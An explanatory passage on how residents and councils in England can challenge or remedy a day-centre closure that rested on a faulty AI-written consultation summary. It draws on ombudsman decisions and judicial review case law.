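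| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Anyone can alert it, but it picks its cases | No fixed limit for an alert | Whether the council met the equality duty | A notice requiring the council to comply, or a court case |
| External auditor | A local elector who objects to the accounts | 30 working days each year | Lawful spending and value for money | A public report, or a request that a court declare spending unlawful |
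| Judicial review | Anyone with a sufficient interest | Promptly and within three months, or six weeks in planning | Whether the decision was lawful | An order quashing the decision, or a declaration that it was unlawful |

### Asking the council to think again

The cabinet can put the closure back on its agenda, read a corrected report and vote again. It can also consider whether closure is a good idea, which no court or regulator will do. But it can refuse a request to reconsider, and if it does, residents' three months to apply for judicial review normally still run from the original vote.

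If the cabinet reconsiders and makes the decision again, the time limit for a legal challenge restarts. In *R (Hughes) v Kirklees Council* (Ward, 2025), the cabinet had approved the transfer of two dementia care homes to a private operator in December 2024. Scrutiny councillors called the decision in and asked the cabinet to look again with several years of financial figures. It did, and confirmed the transfer in February 2025. The council argued that the time limit ran from December, but the judge chose February because the cabinet had retaken the decision on fresh evidence.

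A new vote on the day centre in September would therefore give residents another three months to challenge it. Leaving the matter alone to avoid that risk would be a mistake, because the council would then be carrying out a decision that it knew rested on a false report.

Once a council has issued planning permission, it cannot reverse the decision just by voting again. It has to revoke the permission formally, often paying compensation, or get a court to quash it, as Birmingham did by agreement in the Druids Heath case.

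Reconsideration also means that the cabinet judges its own mistake. If members have already included the saving in next year's budget, they may be reluctant to change their minds, whatever the replies contain.

### Complaints and the ombudsman

Someone who used the day centre can complain to the council about her care and then to the ombudsman, whose service is free. Four months is well within the 12-month limit, which the ombudsman can waive for a good reason. In the ombudsman's *Staffordshire County Council (24 020 438)* decision, the investigator looked at older events because the man had reasonably gone to court first.

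The ombudsman does not hear appeals against decisions. It cannot question the outcome if a council decided without fault, as its decision in *Essex County Council (25 010 580)* explains. Relying on a false summary could well be a fault in how the cabinet decided. If so, the ombudsman would work out, on the balance of probabilities, what injustice the fault caused.

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Guidance on remedies* (2025) explains that a remedy should, if possible, put people in the position they would have been in without the fault. For the day centre, the ombudsman might recommend an apology, new care assessments and another cabinet vote on an accurate report. The ombudsman cannot reverse the closure or force the council to act.

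According to the ombudsman's *What are people complaining about?*, councils acted on 99.9% of formal recommendations in 2025-26, although they did so late in more than 750 instances. If a council refuses, the ombudsman publishes a report, and the council has three months to consider it formally and respond. The next steps, according to the ombudsman's *Manual for Councils*, are a further report and then a public statement of non-compliance. The monitoring officer must also tell councillors about findings of fault.

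Publicity can persuade a council to provide a remedy it has refused. Leicester City Council refused to pay £3,525 to a family it had left in bed and breakfast accommodation for longer than the law allows, and £1,750 to another family in a similar position. It reversed both refusals after the ombudsman told it that a further report was coming, according to the ombudsman's *Families due to receive long-overdue remedies after Leicester City Council reverses refusal*.

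Peters (2026), in *Ombudsman to stop symbolic payouts in council complaint cases*, reported in November that the ombudsman will stop recommending symbolic payments like these in cases lodged from the new year. The payments average between £100 and £250 and recognise harm that the council cannot undo, such as months of worry or a lost chance to influence a decision. AI errors often cause such harm, because nobody can prove what the cabinet would have done with an accurate summary. The ombudsman can still recommend apologies and practical action, but some people may decide that a long complaint is no longer worth the effort.

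### Data protection, equality and audit

The Information Commission is most useful for errors in individual records. If an AI-written case note wrongly says that a woman's daughter visits every day, the woman can ask the council to correct it, and complain to the commission if the council refuses. The commission can order the council to correct the note, but not to restore care she lost because of it. The ombudsman tends to leave complaints about data to the data protection regulator, as happened in a safeguarding case in *New adult social care complaint decisions* (2026), so she may need to complain separately about the note and the lost care.

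It could do little about the sentence "a minority opposed closure", which is false but is not about any identifiable person. The lost letters might be a data protection matter if they contained personal details.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission doesn't rule on individual complaints about the equality duty. It picks cases of wider importance, and it intervened in the Independent Living Fund case described below (Equality and Human Rights Commission, *Commission welcomes court decision overturning abolition of Independent Living Fund*, 2013). It might not be interested in a case about a single day centre, but a case about a summary tool that dozens of councils used and that could not read letters from disabled people would be a much better candidate.

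External auditors are poorly placed to correct this error. Electors can object to items in the council's accounts, but the closure may not involve any unlawful spending. The auditor could still use the annual report on how the council runs itself to criticise weak controls over AI, but that report might arrive more than a year after the vote.

### Going to court after four months

The three-month deadline for seeking a judicial review of the cabinet's vote passed in early June. A court can extend the time if there is a good reason, and a recent case about an adult education centre in Bromley shows what might count as one.

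In *BUJ, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Bromley*, Burns (2026) heard a claim from a 37-year-old autistic man who had attended the Poverest Centre for 14 years. On 22 January 2025 the council decided to close the centre, but it did not write to users until 28 April, after the three-month time limit for a claim had passed. It then referred to a "proposed" closure and to a consultation that it later admitted it had never planned. His family's lawyers lodged the claim on 29 July, the day after the council's formal reply. The judge extended the time limit, and the Court of Appeal agreed because the man could not realistically have sued earlier, according to Solicitors Journal's *R (BUJ) v London Borough of Bromley*.

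The day centre's users would have a harder time, because they knew about the vote in March. They would have to argue that they could not have known the summary was false, since the council had the replies. That argument is reasonable only if they act very quickly once they find out. Someone who had asked for the replies in March would be in a stronger position than someone who had not.

A claim must be filed promptly as well as within three months, so one filed inside that limit can still be too late. Kirklees argued that a claim filed just inside three months was too late, and that a six-week delay had cost it an estimated £107,000. Ward disagreed, partly because the claimant's solicitor had spent much of that time waiting for the council to answer her questions. After undue delay, a court can refuse to quash a decision if quashing it would cause substantial hardship or harm good administration.

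### Why new paperwork cannot repair the old decision

A better equality assessment, written and put on file after the council discovers the error in July, cannot make the March vote lawful. The judge in *Brown, Regina (on the Application of) v Secretary of State* held in 2008 that a public body must fulfil the duty "before and at the time" it considers a policy.

The Court of Appeal applied that principle in *Bracking* (2013), which has much in common with the day centre case. A minister had decided to close the Independent Living Fund, which helped severely disabled people to live in their own homes. Most respondents to the consultation used the fund, and they explained their fears clearly, but officials did not give the minister "an adequate flavour of the responses received" (Andrews, 2014, *Aspinall, Pepper & Ors, R (on the application of)*). The court found the consultation fair but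 quashed the decision because there was too little evidence that the minister herself had understood the likely effects and her legal duties.

People wrote those briefing papers, but a cabinet would be in the same position if an AI summary played down what disabled residents said. Having the original replies on file would not help, because what matters is what the decision-makers knew when they decided.

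The equality duty continues after the vote, so a July assessment is still worth writing. It can inform how the council carries out the closure, or support a new decision. In March 2014, a different minister again decided to close the fund. The High Court rejected a challenge to that decision, and the fund closed in June 2015, the year the government had originally proposed.

Courts are also suspicious of reasons given after a decision. In the 1995 case *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*, a man who had moved from Greece applied for emergency housing. The council refused, and an officer later said this was because the man had accommodation available in Greece, which was not the reason given in the decision letter. The Court of Appeal held that the council could not change its reasons in this way.

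Suppose the cabinet's minutes give "limited public opposition" as a reason for closing the centre. After *Ermakov*, the leader could not expect a judge to accept a statement that members had really cared only about the saving. A judge may accept evidence that clarifies what the minutes mean, and CASCAIDr's *Northamptonshire County Council, ex parte W [1998] ELR 291 (QBD)* (2017) describes a case in which the court admitted a late statement. But it also notes that a court may refuse such a statement even when confident that the reasons are genuine. A language model can now write a plausible set of reasons in seconds, so a dated note from March is much stronger evidence of the members' reasons than a polished statement from July.

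The council can retake the decision and give proper reasons. UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013) describes a parish that challenged a council's decision partly because of its reasons. By the time the case reached the Court of Appeal, the council had retaken the decision with correct reasons, and the parish could not get the original quashed.

### When the error would have made no difference

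Section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, set out in UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different?* (2026), normally requires a court to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different" without the unlawful conduct. There is an exception for cases of exceptional public interest.

Two judgments about the Poverest Centre show how hard it can be to decide whether consultation would have changed a decision. In January 2026 Burns held that Bromley should have consulted the centre's users, but refused to quash the closure because he thought nothing they could have said would have changed the result, given the council's finances and its need for housing. In July the Court of Appeal disagreed and quashed the decision. The centre had 99 users with learning difficulties and disabilities, and they might have persuaded the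 council to keep some courses on the site alongside new homes. The council had already cut its list of surplus properties from 20 to 11 and changed its plans for the centre.

Lord Justice Dingemans accepted that Bromley might well make the same decision again, but was "unable to say that it is highly likely", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Lack of consultation sees Court of Appeal quash decision by council* (2026). He also refused to rule out that a failure to consult could sometimes be harmless.

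Courts are wary of guessing what a decision-maker would have done. Jackson's *The "highly likely" test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act* discusses a 2025 immigration case in which the Home Secretary had not considered using a discretion and produced no evidence of how she would have used it. The Court of Appeal held that the lower court should not have used its own prediction in place of the missing evidence.

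Kirklees won its case even though its cabinet report used an old figure for the cost of private care. The figure, £852.69 a week, was an average from January 2024, and fees had risen since. Ward found this unreasonable but refused a remedy because the council would still have saved about £500,000 a year. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal held that the report was not misleading. 11KBW's *R (Hughes) v Kirklees Council [2026] EWCA Civ 308*, from the chambers whose barristers acted for the council, explains that a series of reports had used the same figures, so members would have known that nobody had updated them.

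The day centre's users have a better case than the Kirklees residents. Members would not have learned from any earlier report that the claim about "a minority" was false. The charity's offer was also a real alternative that the cabinet never considered, like the option of keeping some courses at Poverest. The council would struggle to show that members were highly likely to reject the charity's offer.

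### When the centre has already closed

Winning in court may not reopen a service that a council has closed unlawfully. In 2014 the Court of Appeal held that Shropshire Council had acted unlawfully by closing a day centre without consulting its users. The court refused to quash the closure because the building had shut and the staff had dispersed, according to Legal Action Group's *R (LH) v Shropshire Council*. Nobody had asked the appeal judges for a temporary order to keep the centre open. UK Human Rights Blog (2014) reports that one judge saw no point in consulting people who no longer used the centre.

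The claimant in *Hunt, Regina (on The Application of) v North Somerset Council* was similarly disappointed in 2013. The judges accepted his main arguments about the council's budget but decided it was "too late to unwind what has been done".

Poverest was still open when the Court of Appeal ruled, which made quashing the decision worthwhile. For the day centre, when it closes may matter as much as how serious the error was. If it is still open on 3 July, the users' lawyers should immediately ask the council to promise to keep it open, and seek a temporary court order if the council refuses. If it closed in May and the staff have found other jobs, the users may get only a declaration that the council acted unlawfully.

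Some harm cannot be put right. A frail man who moved into a care home because he had nowhere to go during the day may not be able to move back home. In the Kirklees case, a care home resident who had joined the claim died between the hearing and the judgment.

### What complaints miss

To complain about an AI error, a resident has to see the text, notice the mistake and decide that pursuing it is worth the trouble. She can complain that a note is wrong without knowing that AI was involved, but if she doesn't know, she has no reason to ask for the transcript, and the council may treat the error as one social worker's mistake instead of checking the tool.

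Suppose AI drafting puts serious false statements into 200 people's care records in a year. If half of those people see their record, half of those who see it notice the mistake, and one in five of those who notice complains, the council will receive ten complaints and the other 190 errors will stay on file. People with dementia or little English, and those with no family to help, are probably less likely to be among the ten.

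The ombudsman's figures do not give an error rate either. *Complaints about adult social care rise 22% annually* reports 3,938 complaints and enquiries in 2025-26. The ombudsman investigated 904 of these and upheld 77% of those it investigated. It investigates complaints that look as though they may have merit, so the 77% cannot be taken as the share of all decisions that councils and care providers get wrong.

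False entries also spread before anyone complains. If a January note wrongly says that a woman's daughter visits daily, a March assessment may repeat it and cut her care by five hours a week. A hospital may then copy the assessment into its discharge plan. By September an AI tool that summarises her file will find the claim in three documents, and an officer may think three sources support it when there is only one. Correcting only the January note would leave the other two documents wrong and her care unchanged.

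### Complaints written with AI

Residents can use language models too, and complaint teams are starting to feel the effect. Rhondda Cynon Taf Council in Wales, which has a separate ombudsman, believes that AI tools contributed to a rise in formal complaints about its social services. Lewis, in *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*, gives the figures:

| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
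| All contacts with the feedback team | 735 | 814 |
| Stage one complaints | About the same | 157 |
| Stage two complaints, which need an independent investigator | 4 | 20 |

Enquiries from the ombudsman also rose by 150%. The number of stage one complaints barely changed, so if AI is responsible, it seems to be helping people escalate complaints rather than start them. The council did not count how many complaints AI had written, and a rise from four to 20 could have other causes, such as more disputes about charges.

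A complaint written with AI can still be well founded. The council upheld, at least in part, 14 of the 19 stage two complaints with a recorded outcome. A language model may help people who find official letters difficult, by making it easier for them to explain a real problem. It may also obscure the problem with invented law. Local Government Lawyer warns that AI-written complaints can look well sourced and still fail under scrutiny, so staff have to check the complaint as well as the record it criticises.

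Pressure on English councils is growing for many reasons. The ombudsman received 27,625 complaints in 2025-26, up 33% in a year. It has launched an AI assistant that explains how to complain, and promises in *Introducing the new virtual assistant* that people will continue to make every decision. If complaint teams do not grow too, someone with a serious AI error in her care record will wait longer for an answer.

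### What late review does well

A check after the decision can reveal a pattern that nobody could see in a single case. The ombudsman investigated a complaint that two brothers in Buckinghamshire had gone without speech and language therapy, and found that a change of contract might have affected 400 children. The ombudsman can recommend remedies for people who have not complained, so one family's complaint can help many others. This is especially valuable when an AI tool is faulty, because the tool is likely to make the same mistake in every file with the same feature.

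Late rulings also protect people affected by future decisions. Shropshire's users did not get their centre back, but their solicitors, Irwin Mitchell, say in *Court of Appeal victory confirms Shropshire day centre closure was unlawful* that the council could not close any of its remaining 15 centres without proper consultation. The Poverest ruling should make other councils more careful about consulting before they close a service.

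It is harder to show that the fear of being caught makes officers more careful. An officer who knows that an opponent may demand the raw AI summary has good reason to read it first. But a finding of fault doesn't always prevent another. The ombudsman recently ruled against North Tyneside Council for the second time over the same child's education. Its annual letters are also used to tell councils when the same fault keeps recurring even though they have carried out its recommendations.

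Winning a case may also change the procedure but not the result. On 23 July, less than two weeks after the Court of Appeal quashed the closure of Poverest, a Bromley committee approved plans to demolish it and build 42 affordable homes, according to *Bromley adult education centre closure may be overturned*. The council must still consult the users before it decides whether to close the centre. That consultation is worth having, but the council may still decide against them.

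### Tracing and reopening the affected decisions

Once the council knows that the summary tool skipped handwritten letters, it should look for every other decision with the same fault. Waiting for complaints would leave most of them undiscovered, and a small random sample would probably miss them. The search should go in this order:

1. **Stop things getting worse.** The council pauses the closure and any sale of the building, and suspends automatic deletion of prompts, outputs and transcripts. The monitoring officer hears about it the same day.
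2. **Define the fault.** Staff establish which versions of the tool had it, between which dates, and what kind of document triggered it.
3. **Find the documents.** They list every use that fits that description, including drafts that officers copied into other reports. They also search finished files for distinctive phrases, because the tool's own log will not show where its text went.
4. **Find the decisions.** For each document, they identify what the council decided, who relied on the text and whether anyone has acted on the decision.
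5. **Correct the records.** They mark the false entry as wrong and add the correct information with a date. A later checker can then still see what an earlier decision relied on. The council also tells the hospital or care provider that received the false version.
6. **Tell the people affected.** A short letter explains what was wrong, what the council is doing about it, and how and by when they can challenge the result.

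In a hypothetical example, a council searches for consultations the tool has analysed and finds 60. It compares the number of replies received with the number the tool read, and finds that letters are missing from nine. An officer reads the missing letters. In six consultations they only repeat points the decision-makers already knew, but in the other three they raise something new.

The council does not need to reopen all nine. What it should do depends on whether the error could have mattered and what is still possible:

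| Situation | What the council should do |
|---|---|
| The error could not have affected the decision | Correct the record and tell anyone it misdescribed |
| It could have, and nobody has carried out the decision | Pause the decision and take it again |
| It could have, and the council can still reverse the effects | Restore the service where possible while it decides again |
| It could have, but the effects are permanent | Apologise, reassess each person's needs and offer the best available alternative |

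Someone other than the report's author should make these judgements, since she may find it hard to accept that her report changed the outcome. If the council is unsure whether an error mattered, it should assume the error did, at least for decisions about care or housing.

Other councils have traced people in similar ways after errors that did not necessarily involve AI. Windsor and Maidenhead agreed to review other disabled adult learners' cases after the ombudsman found fault with its refusal of transport to one young woman. West Sussex invited people to get in touch if its assessments had left them unable to reach their day centre. Searching the files is better where the records allow it, because only people who see a public invitation and recognise their own problem can respond to it.

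The new report on the day centre should start from the original replies, not from a corrected version of the AI summary. The officer needs to ask the charity whether its offer still stands, prepare a fresh equality assessment before the vote, and show the cabinet which statements in the March report were false. If costs or users' needs have changed since the consultation, the council may have to consult again. Members can still decide to close the centre, but they must be genuinely willing to keep it open.

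The individual care decisions need separate attention, since a new cabinet vote will not restore five hours of care that a woman lost because of a false note about her daughter. The council should reassess her needs at once and, if she cannot manage safely without the hours, restore them before the reassessment is complete.
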